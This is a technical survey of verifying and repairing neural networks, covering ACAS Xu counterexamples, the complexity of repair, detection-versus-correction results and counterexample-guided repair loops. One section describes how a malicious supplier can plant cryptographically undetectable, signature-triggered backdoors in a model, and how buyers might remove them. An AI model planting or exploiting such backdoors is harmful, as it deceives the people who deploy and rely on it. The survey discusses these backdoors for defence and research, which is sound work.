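# Detecting and correcting violations: from failure reports to repaired models and guarantees by construction

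## Properties, verifiers and counterexamples

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to settle whether a system meets a precise requirement in every case the requirement covers. Computer scientists have long applied it to conventional software. Neural networks, which learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a programmer, are a more recent target, and an annual competition has compared the tools that verify them since 2020. Once a tool has shown that a network violates a requirement, the task of producing a network that meets it is called repair. Another approach, construction, aims to make repair unnecessary by using a training process or a form of model that guarantees the requirement from the start. Ordinary programs and language models raise the same problems, but the vocabulary is most exact for small neural networks, and the standard definitions come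 from work on them.

### Networks and properties

A feedforward neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another through a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and adds a vector of biases. Between layers, every number passes through a simple nonlinear function. In a ReLU network, that function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The weights and biases, stacked into one vector, are the network's parameters, usually written θ. Training sets θ. Afterwards θ stays fixed, so the network is a definite mathematical function and one can prove things about it.

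Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, define a property as a set of inputs paired with a set of acceptable outputs. A network satisfies the property if every input in the input set produces an acceptable output. A specification consists of one or more properties. A counterexample is an input in the input set that produces an unacceptable output. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) gives a simple example in which a function that returns its input unchanged must output at least 1 for every input within 0.1 of 1. The input 0.99 is a counterexample.

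Most of the field uses the same practical example, ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) explains that the system's designers first stored the advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware. An experimental replacement compressed the table into 45 small ReLU networks totaling less than 3 megabytes. Each network takes five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft (the "intruder"), two angles and two speeds. It outputs a score for each of five possible advisories: clear of conflict (no turn needed), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system gives the advisory with the lowest score. The previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation determine which of the 45 networks runs.

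Property 3 of the ACAS Xu set covers a head-on encounter. Its input set is a box in which the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of straight ahead, and flying almost exactly the opposite way, with both aircraft moving at close to 1,000 feet per second or faster. Its output set contains every list of scores in which "clear of conflict" is not the lowest, which means the system must order a turn. The box holds infinitely many inputs, so testing cannot check them all. Earlier certification work had run the collision-avoidance system through 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues considered that insufficient to rule out faulty behaviour between the tested points.

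The engineers who designed the collision-avoidance software wrote these properties themselves, according to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025). Nobody can define in numbers what a picture of a pedestrian looks like, so the usual property for image classifiers is robustness, which means that no small change to a given image may change the output much.

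A guarantee covers only the property that someone chose to specify, so a system can satisfy the property and still fail at its purpose. Property 3 constrains a single output, whereas a collision depends on a sequence of advisories and on how the aircraft responds. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the complete loop of networks and aircraft. They worked backwards from collision states and found encounters in which the original system ends in a collision, even with perfect sensors, instant obedience to every advisory and an intruder that flies straight.

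### Verification as minimisation

To search for counterexamples it helps to have a number that measures how acceptable an output is. A satisfaction function is a function of the output that is non-negative exactly when the output is acceptable. For Property 3 one can take the score for clear of conflict minus the lowest of the other four scores. A positive value means that some turn beats clear of conflict, and a negative value means that clear of conflict wins. (A tie gives zero, and this choice of function lets ties pass.)

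Verification then becomes the problem of minimising f_Sat(net_θ(x)) over all inputs x in the input set, where net_θ is the network and f_Sat is the satisfaction function. The property holds if and only if the minimum is zero or more. Any input that makes f_Sat negative is a counterexample, and the size of the violation is how far the value falls below zero.

Running the network on one input gives an upper bound on the minimum, because the minimum cannot exceed any value the network takes. A single negative value therefore proves a violation, but even a million positive values cannot rule one out, since an untested input might still give a negative value. A falsifier searches quickly for bad inputs but cannot prove that none exist. SobolBox, an entrant in the competition that Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition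 (VNN-COMP 2026)*, is almost purely a falsifier. It spreads sample points evenly over the input box, then runs optimisation from the most promising ones. On ACAS Xu it found 42 of the 47 existing violations. It also answers "holds" when its search finds nothing suspicious, but its developer calls those answers high-confidence and unsound.

A verifier also needs a lower bound, which requires analyzing whole regions of inputs at once. Suppose a network computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) for x between 0 and 1, and its output must stay above −0.6. The true output is always 0. Interval arithmetic, which tracks only the range of each intermediate number, treats the two terms as independent and gives an output range of −1 to 1, which is too wide to prove the requirement. If the input range is split in half, the same calculation gives −0.5 to 0.5 on each half, which is enough. Splitting the problem and bounding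 each part is called branch and bound, and the best tools in the 2026 competition combine it with tighter bounds than plain intervals.

Soundness and completeness describe how far one can trust such an algorithm. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) defines an algorithm as sound if all its counterexamples are genuine and all its proofs valid, and as complete if it produces a proof or a counterexample for any network in finite time. Usage varies, which causes confusion. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) applies soundness only to the answer "holds" and counts a false alarm against completeness. The wider sense of soundness suits repair better, because a developer who changes a network in response to a false counterexample wastes effort and may do damage. In that sense, a verifier is sound and complete, while a falsifier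 is incomplete but sound if it never answers "holds".

### Proof, counterexample or timeout

"Finite time" can be longer than anybody will wait, so in practice a run ends in one of three ways: a proof, a counterexample, or a timeout with no answer. Katz and colleagues met all three on ACAS Xu. Property 3 held on all 42 networks on which they checked it. Property 8 applies when vertical separation is large and the last advisory was weak left, and it allows only clear of conflict or weak left again. After about eleven hours the search produced an input on which the network does something else. Property 7, which forbids strong turns at large vertical separation, timed out. (Papers often label a proof UNSAT and a counterexample SAT, since the tool is trying to satisfy the description of a violation.)

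The tools have become much faster. Ladner and colleagues report that in 2026 three of them settled all 186 combinations of ACAS Xu network and property, including Property 7, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples, under a limit of 116 seconds each. The tools still fail fairly often on larger networks. On a set of 60 robustness questions about six image classifiers, the best tool answered 38, or 63.3%, but the set's designer, Konstantin Kaulen, had deliberately included 18 questions that the same tool had already failed to answer in 1,000 seconds. Among the 60,000 questions from which Kaulen drew the sample, about 5% had timed out. Better engineering will reduce timeouts but is unlikely to eliminate them, because deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete for ReLU networks. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) places repair at a still higher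 level of complexity.

A sound algorithm can also have a faulty implementation. The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for an incorrect one. Even so, eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer on the main benchmarks that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer. The tool in last place gave 955, which its author blamed partly on a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples.

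Counterexamples are easy to check by running the network on the input, except when the output lies within rounding error of the property's boundary. Such an input may violate the property on one machine and satisfy it on another. The organisers now replay every counterexample in one fixed software environment and put outputs that miss a violation by up to 0.0001 in a separate class. Rounding can also undermine proofs. As Cordeiro and colleagues point out, verifiers often reason about a network that computes with exact real numbers, while the deployed network uses rounded ones, so a proof about the first may not hold for the second.

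### What a counterexample leaves out

A model with one parameter shows how little information a genuine counterexample contains. Let f(x) = θ − x, and require f(x) ≥ 0 for every x from 0 to 1. The input set is that interval, the output set is all non-negative numbers, and the output can serve as its own satisfaction value. Suppose training has left θ at 0. The developer runs a verifier, which returns x = 0.5, where the output is −0.5.

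The developer now knows one bad input and the size of the violation there, but nothing about the other bad inputs. Every input above 0 fails, and the worst is x = 1, with an output of −1. A verifier that always returned the worst input would help a little, but most available ones return the first counterexample they find, as Boetius and colleagues noted in a talk on their work. A few tools go further, such as NNV, another competition entrant, which can construct the complete set of counterexample inputs for a network when it runs an exact analysis.

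Even the complete set would not show the cause of the violation. The training examples may have clustered near x = 0, a straight line with this slope may have been the wrong kind of model, or the requirement itself may have been a mistake. The counterexample also does not identify which parameter to change. Here there is only θ, but an ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 parameters, and many different adjustments would correct its output at one bad input. Finally, the developer does not know what a change would break. Raising θ raises the output everywhere, including at x = 0, where the model was already acceptable and where some other component may depend on the present value.

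### Four tasks and six responses

Detection, then, is one task among four. The others are locating the cause, correcting the model and confirming the correction.

Finding the cause of a violation can change what needs correcting. Property 2 of the ACAS Xu set says that the clear-of-conflict advisory must never get the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. Katz and colleagues found violations on 35 networks. The violations came from a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory. This behaviour was judged acceptable, so any fault lay in the property.

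Correction means producing a changed model that satisfies the property and still does its job. How well it still does its job needs a separate measure, such as the training loss or the distance between the old and new parameters. Confirmation requires verifying the changed model, and Boetius and colleagues note that checking a candidate repair means solving the minimisation problem for the new parameters. Properties proved for the old network must also be checked again, because those proofs do not cover the new one. Wurm lists as a separate decision problem whether a network that failed certification can be patched without invalidating the rest of its safety case.

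Instead of correcting a model that violates a property, a developer can withdraw it, restrict it to conditions in which it satisfies the property, or add a component that alters its inputs or outputs. For ACAS Xu, withdrawing the networks would mean going back to the lookup table. Bak and Tran combined a restriction with an added component. They rounded the positions, speeds and headings to a grid before the network ran, and with tighter limits on the aircraft's own speed they could then guarantee safety under their assumptions. They did not change any network's weights, so the networks are as faulty as before without the rounding, and the guarantee does not hold outside the speed limits.

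The remaining responses produce a different model. A patch directly changes some of a trained network's parameters and is meant to leave the rest of its behaviour unchanged. A redesign replaces the form of the model, perhaps with one that cannot produce the unacceptable output. Retraining runs the learning process again, often with the counterexamples added to the data, and may succeed even if nobody has found the cause. Katz and colleagues announced retraining as the remedy for the network that failed Property 8. The retrained network would need its own proof of Property 8 and of every property the old network had satisfied.

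## Why finding a violation is a different problem from removing it

Verification takes the parameters θ as fixed, while repair may change them. In logical notation, ∀ means "for every" and ∃ means "there exists". With x ranging over the input set, verification is the question whether

∀x: net_θ(x) is acceptable,

and repair is the question whether

∃θ ∀x: net_θ(x) is acceptable.

### The order of the quantifiers

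For inputs between 0 and 1, the one-parameter model f(x) = θ − x violates the requirement f(x) ≥ 0 when θ = 0, but any θ of 1 or more repairs it. If the requirement is instead that the output lie within 0.1 of zero, each input has a parameter that satisfies it, namely θ = x, but no single θ works for all inputs because f(0) and f(1) always differ by 1. A repair requires one θ that works for every input (∃θ ∀x). A developer who can fix any one counterexample that a verifier produces has shown only that each input has some θ that works (∀x ∃θ), which does not guarantee that a repair exists.

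One bad input is enough to answer a verification question with a no, but a repair question requires more evidence. To establish a yes, a developer must find suitable parameters and verify them. Establishing a no requires proof that every possible θ has a bad input, and that input may differ between values of θ. Even a hundred failed repair attempts therefore do not prove that repair is impossible.

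### How hard each question is

Complexity theorists group yes-or-no questions by the time or memory a computer needs in the worst case. The class NP contains the questions for which every yes has a short certificate, meaning evidence that a computer can check quickly, and co-NP contains those for which every no has one. Verifying a ReLU network is in co-NP because whenever the answer is no, some input violates the property. The certificate can record which ReLUs pass their input on and which output zero for that counterexample. With this pattern fixed, the network computes a linear function, so linear programming, a fast standard method, can find a violating input. Wurm, drawing on earlier work, lists verification as co-NP-complete, which means it is also at least as hard as every other problem in co-NP.

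The class Σ₂ᵖ (read "sigma two p") is one level above NP. A yes answer still has a short certificate, but checking it means answering a co-NP question. Wurm proves that repair is in Σ₂ᵖ if the changed parameters must come from a finite grid of values, as on hardware that stores each weight in eight bits. The certificate is the list of new parameter values, and checking it means verifying the resulting network.

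If the parameters can be any real numbers, Wurm places repair in a different class, ∃∀ℝ. Problems in this class involve deciding whether there are real numbers such that, for all values of certain other real numbers, a given combination of polynomial equations and inequalities holds. Repair involves polynomials because the parameters are unknown. During verification the weights are constants, so a node computes something like 3x, which is linear in the unknown x. During repair the weight w is also unknown, so the node computes wx, a product of two unknowns, and the next layer multiplies this by another unknown weight v to give vwx.

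Wurm isolates the effect of these products by studying networks with no nonlinear functions. If the weights are fixed, linear programming quickly answers all the usual verification questions about such networks. But if each weight may drift within a tiny interval, as it might on analogue hardware, deciding whether some drift and some input together produce an unsafe output is complete for ∃ℝ, the class of questions about whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. Many verifiers translate a network into a linear program in which some unknowns are whole numbers. Toolmakers cannot extend this translation to drifting weights simply by adding the weights as further unknowns, and Wurm shows that no compact translation of this kind exists unless NP and ∃ℝ are the same class.

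None of this proves that repair is harder than verification, because the two results about repair are upper bounds, which an easier problem would also satisfy. Wurm conjectures, but has not proved, that each version of repair is complete for its class. Repair is at least as hard as verification, however, because Wurm's definition lets the developer change at most k parameters, and with k = 0 the repair question becomes the verification question for the original network. Whether repair is strictly harder remains open.

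More is known about backdoor detection, a related problem with the same ∃∀ form. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off. In an image classifier, the trigger can be a small patch of particular pixel values that makes the network report a chosen class whatever else the image shows. Detecting such a backdoor means deciding whether some patch works on all images. Wurm proves that this problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete when the pixel values come from a finite palette. An algorithm that makes a polynomial number of calls to an ordinary verifier cannot solve it, unless complexity classes that most experts believe to be different are equal. So detection is not always the easier task, and a task's difficulty depends more on how its quantifiers are arranged than on whether it is called detection or repair.

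The choice between a grid and real numbers matters in practice. Wurm observes that repair tools usually search over continuous weights and round the result afterwards. This replaces the original problem with a different one, and the rounding may undo the repair.

For reactive systems, which keep receiving inputs and producing outputs, as a lift controller does, constructing a correct system is provably harder than checking one. Linear temporal logic is a standard language for stating their properties, such as that every call eventually brings the lift. Checking whether a given finite-state controller satisfies a formula is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with memory polynomial in the size of the problem, although the time may grow exponentially. Deciding whether any controller can satisfy the formula, whatever the passengers do, is 2EXPTIME-complete. The time can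 then grow like 2 to the power 2ⁿ, which is already about four billion for n = 5. Every PSPACE problem can be solved in single exponential time, and doubly exponential time provably solves more problems, so the gap does not depend on any conjecture. It arises because the controller must commit to each output before the next input arrives, so the problem alternates at every step between "there is an output" (∃) and "for every input" (∀).

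All these results concern worst cases, so they do not conflict with the speed of current verifiers on ACAS Xu.

### Repairs that are too easy

The question ∃θ ∀x requires only that the repaired model satisfy the property. For example, setting θ to a million in f(x) = θ − x makes every output positive, but also makes the outputs useless to any component that relied on the old values.

The same trick works on ACAS Xu. Suppose a network ignores its five inputs and always gives weak left the lowest score and clear of conflict the second lowest. Properties 3 and 7 hold because neither clear of conflict nor a strong turn ever has the lowest score. Property 8 holds because it allows weak left, and Property 2 holds because it only forbids giving clear of conflict the worst score. A verifier would instantly prove all four properties, even though an aircraft following the network's advice would fly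 in circles.

A limit on the number of changed parameters does not exclude such repairs. A developer can satisfy Property 3 alone by adding a large constant to the one bias that feeds the clear-of-conflict score and changing nothing else. The scores are bounded on a bounded box of inputs, so a large enough constant keeps clear of conflict from ever being lowest there. The repair question for this property therefore always has the answer yes, even with k = 1. With an even larger constant, the network outputs a turn in every encounter, however distant the other aircraft. Wurm's definition also allows limits on the parameter values themselves, and a tight limit would block the large constant but might also block every genuine repair.

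Repair becomes hard when the model must still perform its intended task, because developers can usually measure that performance only through proxies such as accuracy on test data. Theorems that compare detection with correction also need a condition that excludes useless solutions, and the choice of condition substantially affects the result.

### Detecting and correcting errors in a code

In the theory of error-correcting codes, the number of errors a code can detect determines exactly how many it can correct. Suppose someone sends a single bit twice over a noisy line, so the valid messages, or codewords, are 00 and 11. If noise flips one bit, the receiver sees 01 or 10 and can detect the error because neither is a codeword. But each is one flip away from both 00 and 11, so the receiver cannot tell which was sent and cannot correct the error.

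With three copies of each bit, the codewords are 000 and 111. A receiver who sees 001, and who can assume at most one flip, concludes that the sender meant 000. If two bits flip, 000 might arrive as 011. The receiver can still tell that this is not a codeword, but the nearest codeword is 111, so correcting to it gives the wrong bit. The code can detect two errors or correct one, but it cannot guarantee both at once, because 011 might be 111 with one error or 000 with two.

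The general rule uses the minimum distance d, the smallest number of positions in which two codewords differ. Turning one codeword into another takes at least d flips, so the receiver can detect up to d − 1 errors. To correct errors, the receiver needs the damaged message to be closer to the original than to any other codeword, which is guaranteed only for up to ⌊(d − 1)/2⌋ errors, where the brackets mean rounding down. The two-bit code has d = 2 and the three-bit code has d = 3, which gives the numbers above.

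### From rejecting bad inputs to classifying them

In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2022) applies the same reasoning to classifiers. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel it. A robust classifier must still label the input correctly. A detector seems to have an easier job, because it can either label the input correctly or reject it.

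In Tramèr's definition, a detector is robust at distance ε on an image x if it labels x correctly and, for every altered image within ε of x, either gives the correct label or rejects the image. Requiring a correct label on x excludes a useless detector that rejects everything.

Tramèr turns such a detector into a classifier that never rejects. Suppose an attacker moves x by at most ε/2 to produce x̂. The classifier runs the detector on x̂ and returns its label if there is one. If the detector rejects x̂, the classifier searches all inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and returns that input's label. The search always succeeds, because x is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts x. If the search finds a different input, that input is still within ε of x, where the detector never gives a wrong label to an input it accepts. A detector that is robust at distance ε therefore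 yields a classifier that is robust at ε/2, much as a code that detects two errors can correct one.

Conversely, one can turn a classifier that is robust at ε/2 into a detector by rejecting any input within ε/2 of an input that the classifier labels differently. Suppose an attacker moves x by up to ε to a point that the classifier mislabels. The point halfway back to x is within ε/2 of both, so the classifier labels it correctly and the detector rejects the attacker's input. However, the detector also rejects unaltered images that lie this close to a differently labelled input, so its accuracy on unaltered images falls to the classifier's accuracy under attack.

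Tramèr's classifier leaves the detector's weights unchanged and does all its additional work when an input arrives. For every rejected input, it may have to search a region for an accepted one. With a deep network, that search is an intractable optimisation problem of the same sort as the search for a counterexample. The theorem shows how to build the classifier, but the classifier would run too slowly to be useful.

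Turning a detector into a classifier requires no additional training data, and Tramèr uses this to judge published claims about detectors. Evidence in 2022 suggested that robust classifiers were limited by a lack of data, not computing power. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, training against attacks already gave perfect robust accuracy on the training images, but not on new ones. A detector's claimed performance was therefore suspect if it implied a classifier, even a very slow one, far better than any in existence.

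Tramèr examined 14 published detectors, and 12 of them implied a classifier more robust than the best existing one. One detector had a claimed robust accuracy of 75% on CIFAR-10 at a distance of 2.9, which implied a classifier with the same accuracy at half that distance, where the best classifier reached 30%. Most developers had tested their detectors only against fixed attacks, not attacks designed to defeat them, and other researchers later broke many of these detectors. Where robustness was mathematically proven, detectors withstood changes about twice as large as classifiers did at similar accuracy. One classifier provably withstood changes of up to 4/255 in each pixel value on 39% of test images, while a detector withstood changes of up to 8/255 on 37%.

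### Flagging an attack or answering correctly

Tramèr's classifier must always answer. In *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, Gluch and Goldwasser (2025) consider a defender who may decline to answer, which changes how detection relates to correction.

The setting is an exchange in three steps. A trainer produces a model f and gives it to an attacker, the attacker sends back a batch of inputs, and a defender responds. The defender is on the trainer's side and may hold private information from the training. All three can draw correct examples from the same source, and all must work in polynomial time, so none can break the cryptography by brute force.

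In a defence by detection, the defender either flags the batch as suspicious or lets it pass. Such a defence has to satisfy these conditions, each with high probability:

- Correctness: f has a low error rate on ordinary inputs.
- Completeness: the defender does not flag ordinary inputs.
- Soundness: whatever an efficient attacker sends, either f has a low error rate on it or the defender flags it.

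In a defence by mitigation, the defender returns a batch of answers along with the flag. Correctness and completeness stay the same, but soundness now requires that either the defender's answers, rather than f's, have a low error rate or the defender flags the batch.

Under these definitions, a detector is enough for mitigation. The defender returns f's own answers with the detector's flag, which is raised whenever the answers are bad, and flagged answers don't count as failures. This takes no search because mitigation in this sense is a weaker requirement than Tramèr's robust classification, where bad answers count as failures even if they are flagged.

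For classification, a method for mitigation also gives a method for detection. Each input has exactly one right answer, so the defender can compare the mitigated answers with f's. Suppose the permitted error rate is 1%. On ordinary inputs, each set of answers will almost always be wrong on at most 2% of a batch, so the two sets will disagree on at most 4% of it. The defender flags any batch with more disagreement. If an attacker finds a batch on which f is wrong more than 7% of the time but the disagreement is still no more than 4%, the mitigated answers must be wrong more than 3% of the time, and the mitigation guarantee makes that unlikely. The error rates and probabilities get worse by constant factors, but the method is efficient and needs no limit on how far an attacker may alter an input.

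A generative task, such as writing an essay, has many right answers. Two models can both do well with completely different answers, so comparing their answers reveals little. Gluch and Goldwasser construct a generative task for which mitigation is possible but detection is impossible, which shows that no other detection method works in general either.

Each input in this task has a difficulty level. A right answer to an input of level k is an item of level k + √k or higher (with the root rounded down), and a model needs about k training examples to answer inputs up to level k. Answers have the same form as inputs, so an attacker can start with one easy input and feed each answer from the trained model f back to it as the next input until f fails. If f learned from 10,000 examples, the attacker reaches an input of roughly level 10,100 at most. A defender can handle that input by drawing a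 few hundred fresh examples and answering with a slightly stronger model. The attacker has far fewer examples than the trainer had and cannot get anything harder out of f, so mitigation succeeds with a small fraction of the resources used for training.

Detection fails because half of all ordinary inputs are encrypted. The attacker encrypts the hard input too, and the defender cannot tell it from an ordinary encrypted one. Any rule that flagged it would also flag ordinary inputs and break the completeness condition. The encryption lets a model compute on the data without decrypting it. Digital signatures enforce the levels. An item of level k carries a short proof that it was produced using k different signatures, and new signatures come only from new examples. Detection stays impossible even if the defender can draw polynomially many more examples than the trainer and the attacker draws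 only a constant number.

This is an existence proof for an artificial task, and it assumes that all these cryptographic tools exist. It rules out the general principle that a defender must be able to recognise an attack to answer it correctly, but it does not show that detection fails for any actual language model. Gluch's *What Can Cryptography Tell Us About AI?* describes mitigation more practically, as additional computation that refines a language model's output into a safer or more accurate one.

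Gluch and Goldwasser published the equivalence for classification and the single separating task in the April 2025 version of the paper. In July 2025 they added a second generative task, for which the gap is in running time instead of the number of examples. The October 2026 version has a new title and new results, so anyone citing the claims above should cite the 2025 text.

### Removing a backdoor that nobody can find

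Gluch and Goldwasser assume an honest trainer, but a company that buys its model from an outside supplier may not be able to make that assumption. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows how, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious supplier can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will find. One construction hides a signature check inside the network, and anyone who runs the model without the secret key sees only normal behaviour. The supplier, who holds the key, can alter the network's answer to any input by making small changes to the input that encode a valid signature.

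Even so, a buyer can sometimes remove the backdoor. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none. They require a removal method to use fewer resources than training a new model, which the buyer could always do instead.

Their approach grew out of a 1980s technique for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo 100, so that results wrap around after 99, but is wrong on a random 15% of its inputs. To compute 37 + 45, we pick a random number, say 61. We run the program on 37 + 61, which gives 98, and on 45 − 61, which gives 84 after wrapping around. We then run it on 98 + 84, which gives the right answer, 82, without ever running it on 37 + 45. Each of the three runs has a 15% chance of failing, so the result is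 wrong at most 45% of the time. Repeating the procedure with new random numbers and taking the majority answer makes an error very unlikely, without identifying which inputs the program gets wrong.

The same idea works for a model if the correct answers follow a simple enough rule. Suppose the rule is f(x) = θ − x with θ = 1. A supplier delivers a model that follows this rule everywhere except in a narrow band around 0.5, where it outputs −1. A buyer who needs the answer at 0.5 queries the model at two random points to one side, say 0.7 and 0.9, and gets 0.3 and 0.1. Extending the straight line through those points gives 0.5, which is correct. The buyer repeats this with other points and takes the median, in case some queries land in a corrupted spot. Some defences against adversarial examples instead query the model close to the input, which would fail here because an attacker can corrupt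 a whole neighbourhood with hardly any effect on overall accuracy.

Goldwasser and colleagues choose pairs of points that lie on a line with the input in question. Each point, taken alone, is uniformly random over the input set, where an accurate model is usually right. The number of queries does not grow with the number of input variables, n, and the method uses no labelled examples, whereas learning a linear function from scratch takes at least on the order of n examples. However, extending the line can magnify small errors by a factor of about n. The method also works for polynomials, but the magnification then grows very quickly with the degree.

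These methods correct one answer at a time, but for another class of functions, Goldwasser and colleagues recover a complete clean model. The inputs are lists of n values, each +1 or −1. Any function of such a list is a weighted sum of parities, where a parity is the product of some of the entries. The method applies when the correct function is close to one in which every parity that appears has a weight above some threshold. An attacker cannot erase such a parity without making the model less accurate than the buyer will accept. The buyer therefore queries the suspect model only to find which parities matter, and estimates their weights from independent examples. The resulting model is practically the same whichever accurate model the supplier delivered, so any backdoor is gone. For decision trees whose depth grows like the logarithm of n, this takes polynomial time, while a standard method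 for learning them from random examples takes about n^(log n) steps.

All these guarantees assume that the correct answers are close to linear, polynomial or built from heavy parities. A buyer can check the delivered model's accuracy with a modest number of labelled examples, but generally has to take this assumption on trust. The proofs also assume that inputs are uniformly distributed. Photographs and text do not obviously meet either condition, and Goldwasser and colleagues present their results as preliminary evidence that such methods could one day work on real models.

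Without any such structure, removing a backdoor is about as hard as learning from scratch. Suppose the correct answers follow no pattern, like a long table of coin flips. Querying the model at one input reveals nothing about the answer at any other input, so a query is no more informative than a labelled example. Goldwasser and colleagues show that if a removal method uses k examples and q queries on such functions, someone who ignores the supplied model can do equally well with a number of examples proportional to k + q. Similarly, an older theorem shows that for methods that must work on every distribution of inputs, querying even a model that is always correct speeds up learning by at most a constant factor.

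Both limits apply to buyers who can run the model but cannot look inside it. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that Christiano, Hilton, Lecomte and Xu used more advanced cryptographic tools to obtain a similar negative result for defenders who can read the model's weights.

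## Repair loops driven by counterexamples

A repair needs one setting of the parameters that works for every input. Most repair methods keep a list of inputs on which earlier candidates failed, find a candidate that is right on the whole list, and run a verifier on it. If the verifier returns a new failing input, they add it to the list and repeat the process. This avoids searching over all settings and all inputs at once. The idea comes from program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs.

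### Filling the holes in a program

Solar-Lezama, Tancau and colleagues, in *Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs* (2006), introduced a language called SKETCH, in which a programmer writes a program with holes and a solver fills them with constants. The programmer also supplies a specification, which is a slow but obviously correct program for the same task. The completed program must agree with it on every input. If P is the specification, S the program with holes and c the constants, the question is whether

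∃c ∀x: S(x, c) = P(x),

which has the same order of quantifiers as repair.

One of their examples finds the rightmost 0 in a binary word and returns a word with a single 1 in that place. The answer for 011 is 100, and the answer for 111, which contains no 0, is 000. The obvious program checks the bits one by one from the right. A faster program needs only a few machine instructions, and a programmer might remember just its general shape:

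~(x + a) & (x + b)

Here ~ flips every bit, & keeps a 1 only where both words have a 1, and a and b are the holes. With three-bit words, addition wraps around after 7, so there are 8 inputs and 64 ways to fill the holes. The loop might run like this:

1. The list starts with the input 000, for which the right answer is 001. Nine of the 64 fillings give that answer, and the synthesiser happens to pick a = 6, b = 1. The verifier returns the input 001, on which this program outputs 000 instead of 010.
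2. Three fillings are right on both 000 and 001. The synthesiser picks a = 4, b = 1, and the verifier returns 011, on which the program outputs 000 instead of 100.
3. Only a = 0, b = 1 is right on all three inputs. The verifier finds no failing input, so the finished program is ~x & (x + 1).

SKETCH uses two SAT solvers (tools that look for true-or-false values satisfying a logical formula). The first handles only the listed inputs and the second only the current program, so neither has to deal with both quantifiers. *Program sketching* (Solar-Lezama, 2012) calls the method counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS), "inductive" because the synthesiser generalises from examples.

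If the number of inputs is finite, the loop must eventually stop. Each new candidate is correct on every input already on the list, and the verifier returns only inputs on which the candidate is wrong, so no input is added twice. If the inputs are three-bit words, for example, there can be at most eight counterexamples.

The loop can also stop because no candidate fits the list, which proves the task is impossible. For the requirement that θ − x stay within 0.1 of zero, a list containing just x = 0 and x = 1 would be enough to prove this, because no θ is within 0.1 of both.

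The bound is useless for realistic programs, since a 64-bit input has 2⁶⁴ possible values, but in practice the list stays short. Solar-Lezama and colleagues report that the search ended after a few solver calls on real problems, and that it produced the most complex part of an implementation of AES, the standard encryption cipher, in about an hour. The guarantee covers only the input size that the verifier checked. For example, they synthesised Karatsuba's method for multiplying long numbers at a length of 12 bits. The result is correct at every length, but the system proved it only for 12 bits.

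### The smallest change to the weights

*Minimal Modifications of Deep Neural Networks using Verification* (Goldberger, Adi and colleagues, 2020) uses a similar loop to repair neural networks. The verifier does the same job as before, but the synthesiser now has to find new weights that correct the network on every listed input. Goldberger and colleagues look for the smallest such change because they argue that a small change is less likely to disturb behaviour elsewhere.

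An ordinary verifier can find the smallest weight change that corrects a list of inputs if only one layer may change. The inputs are fixed, so the layers before that one compute constants for each input, and the unknown weight changes can be treated as inputs to a new, smaller network. Whether some change of size at most δ corrects the listed inputs is then a standard verification question, and a binary search over δ finds the smallest change. If several layers could change, the unknowns would multiply one another, and the problem could not be translated in this way.

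In their toy network, the input (3, 4) gives the two hidden nodes the values 0 and 2. The output scores are −2 and 2, so the network picks the second label. Suppose the first score must be at least as high as the second, and only the output weights may change. The weights from the second hidden node to the outputs are −1 and 1. Changing both to 0 makes both scores 0, and no repair can keep every weight change below 1. When developers measure a repair by its largest single weight change and alter only the output layer, linear programming is enough to find the smallest repair.

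A small change to a network's weights can still change its behaviour a lot. Goldberger and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits with 97% accuracy. They also trained it to give preset labels to 100 unusual images, called watermarks, so that an owner could recognise a copy of the network. They then computed the smallest change to the output layer that altered the label of a single watermark, which is the same calculation as correcting one bad input. When they measured size by the largest single weight change, the smallest modification reduced accuracy to 87% on average. When they measured it by the sum of all changes, accuracy averaged 94% but fell to 56% in the worst case. Altering all 100 labels at once, with size measured by the largest change, reduced accuracy to about 5%.

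Goldberger and colleagues ran the full loop on one ACAS Xu network that gave the wrong advice in some encounters where only a weak turn or no turn was acceptable. The first two rounds each changed one weight and the third changed two, all by a few thousandths. The researchers stopped the verifier after it had run on the third candidate for several days. The repair had removed some of the violations, but they had no proof about the rest. The counterexamples lay far apart, which suggests that the network's fault was not confined to one small region.

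### Penalised retraining and a final proof

SpecRepair keeps the loop but replaces both of its slow steps. As Bauer-Marquart, Boetius and colleagues (2021), in *SpecRepair*, describe it, a general-purpose optimiser first searches for inputs where the satisfaction function is negative. The tool then resumes training with an extra term in the loss for each counterexample. If the original loss is L(θ) and the counterexamples are x₁, …, xₙ, training now minimises

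L(θ) + Σ μᵢ · max(0, −f_Sat(net_θ(xᵢ))).

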